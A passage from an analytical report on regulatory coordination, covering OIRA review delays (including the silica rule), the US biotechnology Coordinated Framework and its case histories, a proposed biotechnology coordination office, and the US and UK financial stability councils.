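The jump after 2011 led the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises the government on procedure, to commission a study. Copeland (2013), in *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*, analyzed OIRA's records and interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies and departments, who spoke anonymously. Reviews took about 50 days on average from 1994 to 2011, and the average never exceeded 62 days in any year. In the first half of 2013, the average was 140 days. The number of reviews that took more than 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012. OIRA also completed far fewer reviews in 2012, so the share that took more than 90 days rose from about 10 percent to 31 percent.

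These averages lag behind delays because the website records a review's length only when the review ends. A draft that arrived in 2011 and stayed at OIRA until 2013 did not affect the average until 2013. The number of drafts still waiting better shows when the delays began. Batkins (2013), in testimony for the Senate Judiciary Committee, reported that 84 percent of the rules at OIRA in October 2012, just before the election, had been there for more than 90 days. By mid-2013 the figure was 55 percent, even though the average length of completed reviews was near its peak.

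Howard Shelanski took over as administrator in June 2013 and made the backlog a priority. According to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014), the number of drafts under review for more than a year fell from 38 to 21 by March 2014. Fourteen of those had been under review for more than two years, and one, an EPA proposal to make companies report on nanoscale materials, for more than three.

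ACUS's *Statement #18* (2013) summarizes the reasons Copeland's interviewees gave for the slowdown. Some White House officials did not want costly or controversial rules to come out in an election year, and other agencies took longer to comment. OIRA had also become reluctant to send drafts back with a return letter, so a draft it disliked could stay under review. Former OIRA officials and others also said the office had lost staff.

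Batkins saw no evidence that anyone had deliberately stopped rules for political reasons, but he testified months before the Post published its interviews. Those interviews and Copeland's separate ones both suggest that the election was a reason for the delays.

Alexander Bolton, Rachel Potter and Sharece Thrower (2016) found in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* that reviews took longer when OIRA had fewer staff. A president who shrinks the office may therefore delay even the rules he wants. A shortage of staff may help explain why reviews had been getting longer since the 1990s, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden jump in 2012, which the election explains better. OIRA lost staff gradually over three decades, and the average review became 39 days shorter in 2015, the year its staff was smallest.

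ACUS recommended giving OIRA more staff or lending it analysts from the agencies. It also proposed that OIRA either return any draft it had held for 180 days or publicly explain the delay. That would be a weak form of comply or explain, applied to the central body.

### Review times in 2025 and 2026

The average review time has never returned to the old norm of 50 days. Since 2017 it has been between 59 and 81 days, which is within the 90-day limit.

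Reviews completed in 2025 took an average of 78 days. Economically significant rules averaged 40 days, their shortest average since 2009, and the rest averaged 89, their longest since 2015. The change of president probably accounts for some of the 89-day average. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* shows that 100 of the year's 450 reviews ended in January, and 71 of these appear to have been withdrawals. Many of the withdrawn drafts must have been left over from the Biden administration, and some may have been waiting a long time. Their time at OIRA counts toward the average, although they produced no rules.

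In 2026, reviews seem to have been quick for rules the administration wanted. Mondaq's *SEC Submits Several Rulemakings For Review* (2026) says that OIRA has typically reviewed most Securities and Exchange Commission proposals in much less than 90 days. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* (2026) predicted that OIRA would need only weeks to review the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's proposal to reconsider a Biden rule on access to bank data. Both timelines fit the short targets that OIRA's October 2025 memo set for repeals.

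The rest of the process can be slow even when review is quick. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* reported that agencies were missing the dates in the administration's first regulatory agenda, which had also come out late. OIRA normally publishes the fall agenda by early January. It released the fall 2025 edition in July 2026, when many of the planned actions were probably out of date, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB releases its Fall 2025 Unified Agenda of Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026).

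### The silica rule

The best-known long review concerned silica, a mineral in sand, stone and concrete. Cutting or grinding these materials releases a fine dust that scars the lungs, a disease called silicosis, and can cause lung cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most workplaces, took decades to tighten its limits on the dust:

- **1971:** OSHA adopts its first limits, based on standards from the 1960s.
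- **1974:** The government's workplace health research institute recommends a stricter limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air.
- **1997:** OSHA puts a new silica rule on its agenda.
- **2003:** A panel on small businesses reports on OSHA's draft.
- **February 2011:** OSHA sends its proposed rule to OIRA. The 90 days end in May.
- **August 2013:** OIRA clears the proposal after two and a half years, and OSHA publishes it the next month.
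- **December 2015:** The final rule goes to OIRA, which takes about three months.
- **March 2016:** OSHA publishes the final rule, with the limit recommended in 1974.
- **September 2017:** OSHA starts enforcing the rule on construction sites. Most other industries follow in June 2018.

While reviewing the proposal, OIRA held nine meetings with industry and one with the proposal's supporters. Companies argued that the cost far exceeded the benefits. OSHA estimated that the rule would save 700 lives and prevent 1,600 cases of silicosis a year, as ProPublica reports.

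If OSHA was right, and if the rule took effect two and a half years later than it otherwise would have, the delay means 2.5 × 700 = 1,750 more deaths and 4,000 more cases of silicosis. Excluding the 90 days OIRA was entitled to, the figure is about 1,575 deaths. Few of these people would have died while the draft was at OIRA, because silica usually kills slowly and OSHA expected the rule to prevent 700 deaths a year only after workers had spent whole careers under the new limit. Most of the deaths will occur over the following decades, among people who breathed more dust in the extra years under the old limits.

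Both assumptions could be wrong. OSHA lowered its estimate to a little over 600 lives a year in the final rule, which would reduce the total to about 1,500. A prompt review also might not have brought the final rule forward by the same amount. OSHA took two and a half years after the proposal to hold hearings, read comments and finish the rule, and it might have worked more slowly if the delay had not drawn criticism.

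OSHA took more than seven years after the small-business panel to send OIRA a proposal, longer than the review itself. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2013), a research center at New York University, told ACUS that long reviews are sometimes unavoidable, but suggested that when OIRA lacks information, it should either announce a timetable for getting it or return the rule to the agency. OIRA did neither with the silica rule. The Post listed silica among the rules that stalled before the election, and the election is a more likely explanation for the delay than a shortage of data, since researchers had studied silica dust for decades.

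### Avoiding review

A slow or hostile review may also affect rules that never reach OIRA. Alex Acs and Charles Cameron (2013) distinguish two such effects in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and “OIRA Avoidance” in the Agencies?* An agency may drop a rule that it expects OIRA to block (the chilling effect), or it may pursue the same policy in a way that escapes review (OIRA avoidance).

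*Agency Self-Insulation under Presidential Review* (2013), by the law professor Jennifer Nou, describes how an agency might shield its decisions from White House review. It can issue guidance, which explains how the agency reads existing law, or set policy by deciding individual cases. It can also submit a draft close to a legal deadline, so that OIRA has little time to object, or split one rule into several smaller ones. Nou argues that agencies cannot make review impossible, but they can make it harder for the president's staff, who have limited time.

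An agency that splits a costly rule in two may still face White House review. Suppose a rule would cost \$150 million a year, and the agency divides it into two that cost \$75 million each. Neither reaches the \$100 million threshold, so the agency may escape the full cost-benefit analysis. But OIRA can still call both rules significant because they raise new policy questions, in which case it reviews them. The agency also has to manage two rounds of public comment and perhaps two lawsuits.

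Widespread splitting should produce more and shorter rules, but for most of the period rules became fewer and longer. According to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats* (2026), agencies issued about 4,500 final rules a year in the late 1990s and about 2,300 in 2025. By Crews's figures, the average final rule took up 6.6 pages in the Federal Register in 2012 and 13.9 in 2024, before dropping to 6.7 in 2025. Some agencies may still have split particular rules, which national totals would not show. The totals also don't cover guidance, which is probably the easier way to escape review.

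Agencies can legitimately move faster in an emergency. Under the 1993 order, an agency facing an emergency must notify OIRA as soon as possible and follow the usual steps as far as practicable. The agency can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. This often saves more time, because the agency skips the proposal and goes through OIRA once before the rule takes effect instead of twice. OIRA reviewed 77 interim final rules in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with 25 in 2019. The average review of an economically significant rule fell from 77 days to 57.

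OSHA's emergency rules show how much review time depends on what the president wants. In 2021, OIRA took about 45 days to review an emergency rule to protect health care workers from COVID-19. That autumn, it took 20 days to clear a rule that President Biden had announced on television, which required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against the virus or tested for it. The Supreme Court blocked that rule two months after OSHA published it.

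### Review as a share of the whole process

OIRA review accounts for a small part of the time it takes to issue an ordinary rule. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) puts formal review at 3 to 9 percent of the total for economically significant rules. OSHA's record suggests a similar share. The GAO found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years, on average, to develop and issue a standard. Two 50-day reviews would be about 4 percent of that time, and two 78-day reviews about 6 percent.

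These percentages leave out informal review and the time agencies spend on analysis because they know OIRA will ask for it. They also leave out any time review saves by settling disputes between agencies before they reach court, which nobody has measured well. Legal Planet concludes that because nobody knows how much each cause contributes to delay, the government should shorten every step it can without much loss of quality and require a strong case for adding any new step.

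OIRA's two reviews of the silica rule took about two years and nine months. That was about a seventh of the 19 years OSHA spent on the rule, and less than 7 percent of the 42 years between the research institute's recommendation and a binding limit.

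## Biotechnology: coordinating three US agencies from the White House since 1986

OIRA reviews agencies' rules one at a time. For genetically engineered products, the White House instead published an agreement in 1986 on which agency would regulate which products, and left the remaining disputes to a committee of agency officials. The arrangement had no permanent expert staff, so its record gives some idea of what a corps like Breyer's could have added.

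### Dividing products by use

By the early 1980s, companies wanted to release engineered microbes into fields, and Congress had passed no law written for such organisms. The Reagan administration formed an interagency working group in the spring of 1984 and published a draft plan that December. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which the president's science adviser heads, issued the final version, the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, in June 1986.

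The working group decided to rely on existing laws, which OSTP said could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new ones could. A single law for all engineered products also seemed impossible because they would have so many uses. A product's use therefore determined which agency regulated it. The FDA took foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) took plants and plant pests, and the EPA took microbial pesticides and many other engineered microbes. When several agencies had authority over a product, the framework usually made one of them the lead. For example, a company with an engineered bacterium that kills crop insects would go to the EPA, which would involve the USDA if the bacterium might also harm plants.

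People usually describe this as regulating the product and not the process, so that an engineered tomato faces the same questions as any other new tomato. From the start, the principle had exceptions that depended partly on how an organism was made. The EPA reviewed microbes whose makers had deliberately combined genes from different genera, and the USDA required permits for engineered organisms that contained genetic material from a plant pest. Forty years later, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created, still criticized such tests in *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026).

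### The committee

The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee began work in October 1985, eight months before the final framework came out. Its members were senior officials who kept their jobs at the agencies that regulated biotechnology or funded research on it, including the FDA, EPA, USDA, National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation (NSF). The committee could hold public meetings, write common definitions and urge members to adopt them, but it could not overrule anyone. The administration had first proposed a stronger board with supervisory and reviewing powers (Hoffmann 1989, Drake Law Review).

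The committee helped make the agencies more consistent. The agencies agreed to aim for common definitions as far as their laws allowed, to make their reviews equally rigorous, and to let one another's scientists take part. They also adopted versions of the committee's definitions of a pathogen and of an organism that combines genes from different genera. But when the framework came out, they had no shared definition of releasing an organism into the environment. A release could trigger a review, and one agency might regard a fenced test plot as contained while another did not.

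The committee also depended heavily on the president's science adviser. In late 1987 the adviser, William Graham, told a reporter he had suspended it. Baskin, in *Graham Shakes Up U.S. Biotech Panel*, reports that Graham wanted a group more directly under his control. A year later the committee was working again, chaired by the director of NIH. Graham had forced out the previous chair, David Kingsbury of the NSF, according to The Scientist's *White House Forms Life Sciences Panel*.

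Critics complained both that the committee did too little and that it did too much. *Critics Rip U.S. Biotechnology Panel* (Mervis) describes a report that accused the committee of encroaching on other agencies' authority and hiding its work from the public. Both complaints can be true, because a committee with no formal powers can still put private pressure on a member.

The committee's members never agreed on which organisms needed federal review before release. Around 1990 the administration replaced the committee with a subcommittee on biotechnology research, and the dispute moved to the Council on Competitiveness, a group of senior officials under Vice President Dan Quayle. A permanent expert staff would have been harder for one adviser to suspend. But it probably could not have settled the dispute, because the agencies disagreed about how much caution to require as well as about the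 science, and someone with authority over all of them had to decide.

### Maize for animals only

The framework's table of responsibilities had entries for pesticides made from microbes and for plants, but none for plants that make their own pesticide. The EPA claimed authority over these plants and proposed rules for them in 1994, but did not finish them until 2001. In the meantime it approved individual crops, including StarLink, a type of maize that produces a protein toxic to insects.

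The protein broke down slowly in tests that imitated digestion, as some food allergens do. In 1998 the EPA therefore approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. The company that sold it had to make sure farmers kept it separate from other corn. In September 2000 a coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and the developer, by then part of Aventis, gave up StarLink's approval. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1 percent of the country's corn acreage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from people who thought they had reacted to StarLink and found no evidence that the protein had caused an allergy.

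Each agency had done the job the framework gave it. The EPA judged the pesticide, the USDA found that the plant was not a pest, and the FDA was responsible for keeping illegal pesticide residues out of food. But the approval relied on keeping the crop separate from other corn, and American grain elevators routinely mix corn from many farms. None of the three agencies had to show that the separation would work before farmers planted the crop.

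This case is the strongest argument for a cadre in the framework's history. An official who had worked in both grain inspection and pesticide approval would probably have seen the problem at once. But the USDA already employed people who knew how grain elevators work, and the EPA could have asked them. After the recalls, the EPA stopped approving crops for feed alone if they might end up in food.

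### A mosquito with three regulators

Engineered mosquitoes raised the simpler problem of which agency should regulate them. The males, which do not bite, carry a gene that kills their female offspring, so releasing enough of them shrinks the local population and may reduce diseases such as dengue. According to NSCEB's history of the US case, the developer applied to the USDA for field trials in 2010, and the USDA referred the matter to the FDA in 2011. The FDA worked on an environmental assessment until 2016. In 2017 the agencies decided that a mosquito released to reduce mosquito numbers is a pesticide, which made it the EPA's responsibility. The developer started again with the EPA, and field trials ran from 2021 to 2024. After 15 years, the product still had no full approval.

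NSCEB contrasts this with the Rainbow papaya, which resists a virus that was destroying Hawaiian farms. The same three agencies reviewed the papaya in two years, and farmers could plant it commercially in 1998. The comparison is a little unfair because mosquitoes, unlike papaya trees, can leave the place where they are released. NSCEB also makes a better comparison, with Brazil, which took nine years to approve the mosquitoes. A clear route therefore would not have made the American review quick, but it might have saved several years. Objections from Florida Keys residents to a trial there also caused some of the American delay.

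Fixing this required someone to decide whether the insect was a plant pest, an animal drug or a pesticide. A good lawyer with the power to bind all three agencies could have done that in 2010, without a cadre of expert officials.

### Twenty years for a fish

The AquAdvantage salmon carries a growth hormone gene from another salmon species and reaches market size in roughly half the usual time. Its developer, AquaBounty, began the FDA process in 1995. The framework's table put engineered animals under the USDA, with the FDA involved when they were for food. The FDA instead handled the salmon on the theory that the added DNA was an animal drug, but it did not publish guidance confirming this approach for engineered animals until 2009.

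In 2010 FDA staff concluded that the fish was safe to eat. The agency published a draft environmental assessment in 2012 and approved the salmon in November 2015, on condition that the company raise only sterile females in tanks on land. Congress then blocked imports until the government settled how to label the fish, and the FDA lifted the ban in 2019. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had not properly examined what would happen if the fish escaped and bred, or the possible effect on endangered wild salmon, but left the approval in place. AquaBounty stopped farming fish in 2024.

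The company spent part of these 20 years producing its data, so the agencies were not responsible for the whole period. The five years after FDA staff judged the fish safe to eat are harder to excuse. Better-informed officials could have brought in the government's fisheries scientists sooner and perhaps avoided the court's criticism, but they could not have stopped Congress from blocking the imports.

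### Eighteen months to write, 23 years to start

The White House has issued the framework and its two revisions at about the same speed each time:

| Version | Work begins in public | Final text | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | December 1984 | June 1986 | 18 months |
| First revision | July 1990 | February 1992 | 19 months |
| Second revision | July 2015 | January 2017 | 18 months |

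The long delay came between the last two, when the White House went more than 23 years without ordering a revision. The White House's *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (2016) acknowledged that the system had become hard to navigate, especially for small companies. The 2017 text used tables and examples to explain each agency's role, but it gave no agency new powers.

Presidents Trump and Biden each ordered further simplification, in 2019 and 2022, and the agencies mostly responded by changing their own rules. In 2020 the USDA exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced. A federal judge struck down that rule in December 2024. Developers told NSCEB that such exemptions still differ between agencies.

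Full-time staff would have been most useful here. Committee members work on the framework when someone convenes them, whereas a small permanent office would have had to explain every year why the text was out of date. Later committees did not fill this gap. In March 2024 the White House created a National Bioeconomy Board with members from 12 departments and offices, but the list in National Law Review's *White House Launches National Bioeconomy Board* omits the EPA, one of the three main regulators.

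### Promoting an industry

Critics have long said that the framework served the industry more than the public. The Reagan administration openly wanted the industry to grow. OSTP wrote that the working group had sought enough flexibility "to avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry", and the White House predicted in its announcement that biotechnology would become a major industrial force (Reagan Library, 1986). Relying on existing laws also spared the administration a fight in Congress over new ones. The committee included agencies that mainly funded research, and both Kingsbury and the NIH director who replaced him came from such agencies.

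That is good evidence that the framework's designers favored the technology, but weak evidence of capture, because it does not show that companies caused the policy. The committee did so much in private that outsiders cannot compare what agencies first wanted with what they accepted.

Defenders point out that engineered varieties came to cover more than 90 percent of American corn, soybean and cotton acreage, and that in 2016 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were riskier to health than conventional ones. The National Academies also found that weeds resistant to the herbicides used with some of the crops had become a major problem for farmers. The health findings are reassuring about the crops but less so about the regulators, since the crops might have been just as safe under weaker rules. No one could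 confirm that StarLink caused any allergies, but the separation meant to keep it out of food had failed.

The industry now complains that regulation is too slow and expensive. According to NSCEB, small companies suffer most because they cannot afford to spend months working out which agency to approach. Large companies can, so a confusing system may protect them from competitors even if none of them designed it that way.

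### The proposed coordination office

On April 8, 2025, NSCEB recommended a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. The commission's four members from Congress introduced bills to create the office the next day. NSCEB's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act 2025* (2025) justifies the bills by describing the existing federal effort as a "jumble" of strategies, investments and committees.

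*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bice, 2026) is the most detailed recent version. The president would appoint a director, who would co-lead a committee of senior officials from eight departments and agencies. The office would hire its own scientists, lawyers and regulatory specialists outside the normal civil service rules, with pay capped at the president's salary. It would run fellowships that send federal employees to work in other agencies, a small version of the career path Breyer wanted. It would also negotiate agreements between agencies that set out a route, timelines and handovers for each type of product. If the agencies could not agree in time, the director of OMB would negotiate the agreement and oversee any rule changes. After 20 years the office would shrink to a secretariat.

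This would have worked well for the mosquito, since a deadlock over jurisdiction would have gone to OMB. Agreements on handovers might also have exposed the hole in the StarLink approval. But the office would have almost none of the political insulation that Breyer proposed. Under Bice's text, it must coordinate the easing of regulation for familiar products. It also has duties on safety and on gaps in regulation, but no matching instruction to tighten rules that prove too weak. The director may accept unpaid help, and without strict limits on who may provide it, companies could offer the office free expertise, an easy route to information capture. The industry's main trade group called for a White House Office of Biotechnology in late 2026, according to BioSpace's *BIO pitches US plan to beat China in biotech ‘space race’* (2026).

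Congress has moved slowly on the bills, which were still pending in May 2026. In June, Representative Stephanie Bice offered the text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, with co-sponsors from both parties (NSCEB, *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*). That summer the House Appropriations Committee endorsed central coordination in a report and told OMB to identify overlaps and gaps in biotechnology regulation, according to NSCEB (2026). In mid-November the defense bill was still unfinished, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it without the commission that proposed the office, because the commission's legal authority expires on December 31, 2026.

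## Financial stability councils in the United States and Britain

The biotechnology committees lasted only as long as a president or science adviser took an interest in them, but after the 2008 financial crisis the United States and Britain wrote their financial coordinating bodies into law. Before the crisis, the United States divided financial regulation mostly by type of firm, while Britain had a single regulator for banks, insurers and securities firms, which worked alongside the Bank of England and the Treasury. No single body in either country had clear responsibility for systemic risk, meaning danger to the financial system as a whole. Lehman Brothers was a securities firm and American International Group (AIG) was mainly an insurer, yet trouble at both spread to banks around the world.

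Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in July 2010. Britain's Financial Policy Committee, part of the Bank of England, began as an interim body in 2011 and received its legal powers in April 2013.

### Members, staff and powers

The US council is mostly a committee of agency heads. Under *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*, in the U.S. Code, the Treasury secretary chairs it, and eight of the other nine voting members run financial regulators. The tenth is the only one who holds a seat because of personal expertise, which must be in insurance. The president appoints this member for six years with the Senate's consent.

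The British committee has 13 members under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, as amended. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints five from outside the Bank, and must first be satisfied that each has relevant knowledge or experience.

| | US council | British committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Treasury secretary | Governor of the Bank |
| Voting members | Nine heads of agencies and departments, one insurance expert | Six Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), five outside experts |
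| Non-voting members | Two directors of Treasury offices, three state regulators | One Treasury official |
| Staff | A small Treasury office, plus the Office of Financial Research | The Bank's own staff |
| Orders to regulators | Almost none | Binding directions, using tools that the Treasury has approved |
| Recommendations | Regulator complies or explains within 90 days | Regulator complies or explains as soon as reasonably practicable |
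| Action on a named firm | Can place it under Federal Reserve supervision | None |

The US council can single out a company but usually cannot order a regulator to do anything, while the British council's powers are nearly the reverse. The US council can set aside a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule by a two-thirds vote, but it never has. Under the U.S. Code, its rulings on disputes between agencies over which is responsible for something are not binding, and no agency has ever asked for one.

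The British committee can order the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, to apply a measure to a whole class of firms, but not to one named firm. The Treasury decides which measures the committee may order, normally with Parliament's approval. In an emergency the Treasury can act first, but its decision lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

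The Office of Financial Research gives the US council a permanent research staff, which the biotechnology committees lacked. It collects data on financial markets and studies threats to them. Congress gave its director a six-year term, meant to span administrations, but no protection against dismissal. No director has served a full term, and the office has not had a permanent director since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

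### Four designations

The council's main power is designation. By a two-thirds vote that must include the Treasury secretary, it can find that a financial company other than a bank could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets stricter standards for it. The council has used this power on four companies:

| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
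|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court judgment |

The Financial Stability Oversight Council made its first two designations nearly three years after Congress created it. It spent 21 months producing its procedural rule and another 15 applying it. The Federal Reserve then proposed special standards for designated companies but never finished them, so none of the four companies designated ever had to meet them.

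GE Capital's exit is the best evidence that designation could work. The lender sold \$272 billion of assets and cut its short-term borrowing by 86 percent, which made its potential failure less dangerous. Prudential's exit is much harder to defend because its total assets had grown since the council designated it, and the council redacted much of its published explanation.

MetLife, a life insurer, sued over its designation, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck it down as arbitrary and capricious. The council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it had assumed the distress and looked at the consequences. It also hadn't estimated the losses that MetLife's failure would cause other firms. And it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife,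 although Collyer reasoned that a heavy enough cost could weaken the company.

The council had a reasonable reply, because the legal test is whether a company's distress *could* threaten stability, not how likely that distress is. Regulators in 2007 would probably have thought AIG's collapse unlikely. The judgment is stronger on the council's failure to follow its own guidance. No higher court decided the matter, because the first Trump administration dropped the appeal.

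The council hasn't designated a company since, but it has kept rewriting its guidance on designation. The 2019 version made designation a last resort and required a cost-benefit analysis, and the 2023 version dropped both conditions. In March 2026 the council proposed restoring them (Federal Register, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that the cost-benefit requirement is consistent with Collyer's opinion. The proposal also raises the threshold for a threat, from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system to a breakdown that would severely damage the whole economy. In July the council was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

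The Congressional Research Service gives several reasons why designation failed politically. Only four companies were designated, so each could complain that its competitors had escaped. Three of the four were insurers, which let the industry argue that the federal government was taking over the states' job of regulating insurers. The Federal Reserve also struggled to adapt bank rules to companies that weren't banks.

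The U.S. Financial Stability Oversight Council also has a less well-known power to designate payment and clearing systems, which settle trades between financial firms. It designated eight in 2012, and all eight still have that status. They kept their existing regulators and mostly faced stricter versions of familiar rules, so they had much less reason to fight designation.

### Pressure over money market funds

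A money market fund takes investors' cash, lends it for short periods and aims to keep each share worth one dollar. In September 2008 a fund that had lent to Lehman Brothers could not pay investors a full dollar per share, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wanted stricter rules for these funds, but in August 2012 she gave up on a vote because three of the five commissioners opposed her.

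The council offered a way around them. Reportedly at Schapiro's request, it published proposed recommendations in November 2012. If it had finalized them, the SEC would have had to adopt them or something similar, or explain its refusal in writing within 90 days, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. The council never finalized them. The SEC wrote its own proposal in 2013 and adopted a rule in July 2014, 20 months after the council's proposal and nearly six years after the run.

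The episode is the council's only use of this formal procedure. It suggests that a threat can make a stalled regulator act, but the SEC had also gained a new chair and new commissioners by 2014, and the rule still passed by only three votes to two. The rule allowed certain funds to charge for withdrawals or suspend them when they ran short of cash, which gave investors a reason to withdraw their money before that happened. Investors ran again in March 2020, the Federal Reserve had to step in, and the SEC rewrote the rule in 2023.

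Only the head of each agency sits on the council, so the head of a commission can support a recommendation there and still be outvoted by the other commissioners.

### The 2014 mortgage limit

Britain's committee got a faster result with a recommendation in June 2014. House prices were rising quickly, and the committee worried that households were taking on too much debt. It recommended that the PRA and FCA stop lenders from making more than 15 percent of their new mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. A household earning £50,000 reaches that ratio with a £225,000 mortgage, and a lender that makes 1,000 mortgages can make up to 150 at or above that ratio.

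Both regulators complied, and the limit took effect on October 1, 2014, a little over three months after the recommendation. Lenders as a group were below 15 percent at the time, so the limit guarded against a future boom without immediately cutting lending. That probably made it easier to accept. Acceptance was also easier because the heads of both regulators sat on the committee, which tries to decide by consensus, and had helped to write the recommendation.

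The committee's binding power was slower. In mid-2015 it directed the PRA to limit how far the largest banks could fund themselves with borrowed money, and the rules took effect the following January. The comparison suggests that a comply-or-explain recommendation can work about as fast as an order when the regulators agree. It doesn't show that recommendations are better, because writing bank rules is more complicated than capping a share of mortgages.

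The committee can move much faster when it sets a requirement itself. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, it cut to zero a buffer of extra capital that banks build up in good times. The cut took effect immediately and was meant to keep banks lending.

The mortgage limit falls hardest on people with modest incomes in expensive areas, especially first-time buyers. In July 2025 the committee recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15 percent as long as the market as a whole stayed near that level.

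### Pension funds: a warning in 2018, a crisis in 2022

The committee's worst failure involved a danger it had already noticed. Many British employers promise pensions payable over decades, and the present cost of those promises rises when interest rates fall. To protect themselves, pension funds bought long-dated government bonds, whose prices also rise when rates fall. Many could not afford enough, so they borrowed to buy more, a strategy known as leveraged liability-driven investment.

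Suppose a pension fund puts in £10 million, borrows £20 million and buys £30 million of long-dated bonds. A one-point rise in interest rates can cut the price of such bonds by about 20 percent, or £6 million here. The fund's own stake falls to £4 million, and its lenders demand more security at once. If the fund cannot find cash quickly, it has to sell bonds, which pushes prices down further and forces other funds to sell. The fund is short of cash, but it may be no worse off overall because its pension promises have become cheaper too.

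In November 2018 the committee examined how pension funds and other investors used borrowing and derivatives. It considered a sudden one-percentage-point rise in interest rates, judged that investors could broadly meet the resulting demands for cash, and wanted regulators to monitor the risk more closely. The Pensions Regulator surveyed funds the next year, but nobody required them to hold larger buffers.

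On September 23, 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Long-term interest rates rose by more than a percentage point within days, and pension funds began selling bonds to raise cash. On September 28, at the urging of its Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated bonds. It bought about £19 billion, and the cycle of bond sales and rising rates stopped.

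The committee therefore had almost four years' warning, and the Bank ended the crisis five days after it began, but in between there was no rule on how large a rise in rates the funds had to withstand. In March 2023 the committee recommended that pension funds' strategies be able to withstand a rise of at least 2.5 percentage points. In the example, such a rise would cause a loss of £15 million, so the fund would have needed £15 million of its own money instead of £10 million. The Pensions Regulator published matching guidance the next month.

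The law helps to explain the gap. The committee can direct only the FCA and the PRA, and only they must comply with its recommendations or explain why they haven't. It can make recommendations to anyone else, including the Pensions Regulator, but those bodies can ignore them. The Pensions Regulator's job was to protect pensions, not the bond market, and many of the investment funds were in Ireland and Luxembourg.

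This only partly excuses the committee. The FCA regulated many of the managers who ran the strategies, so the committee could have recommended that it act. The committee understood how the danger worked but underestimated its size. A stronger power would not have helped much if the committee thought a one-point shock was a severe enough test. Better analysis might have changed both the test and the response.

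The US council had a similar failure. Its 2022 annual report covered interest-rate risk in a box on page 38. Regulators took no public action before the following spring, when that risk contributed to three of the four largest bank failures in American history. The Congressional Research Service suggests that an annual report listing every possible threat does not prioritize them, and may mainly protect officials from blame.

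### The council since 2025

The second Trump administration has sharply cut the Office of Financial Research. The office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* shows 189 full-time staff in the 2025 fiscal year and 72 in 2026. Spending would fall from \$100.5 million in 2025 to \$62 million in 2027. In March 2026 the office still had about 100 people and was preparing layoffs to reach 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports a much smaller budget for the council, \$9.3 million for 2027.

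The cuts are easier to defend for the office's research than for its data, which are harder to replace. The Federal Reserve has its own financial stability division, and universities produce similar research. The office recently began collecting figures on a kind of short-term loan between financial firms that regulators had never been able to see, adding more than \$5 trillion of lending to the \$7 trillion already visible. Borrowing of this sort forced the British pension funds to sell.

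The council's priorities have also changed. In September 2025 it disbanded two committees on climate risk that it had set up under President Biden. In its annual report that December, the council made AI one of four priorities and recommended that its AI working group look for "regulatory impediments" to financial firms' use of the technology, according to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for ‘robust’ use of AI in banking*. From March to May 2026 the council's staff and the Treasury held four roundtables on AI with financial firms, technology companies and regulators. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the council's office, said old rules can make firms reluctant to innovate, and "that reluctance in itself can become a source of financial stability risk" (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026)).

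Skinner has a point, since a bank that cannot use AI to detect fraud or cyberattacks may be more vulnerable to both. But almost any rule slows some innovation, so this definition of risk could turn a body that Congress created to find gaps in regulation into one that mostly looks for rules to remove.

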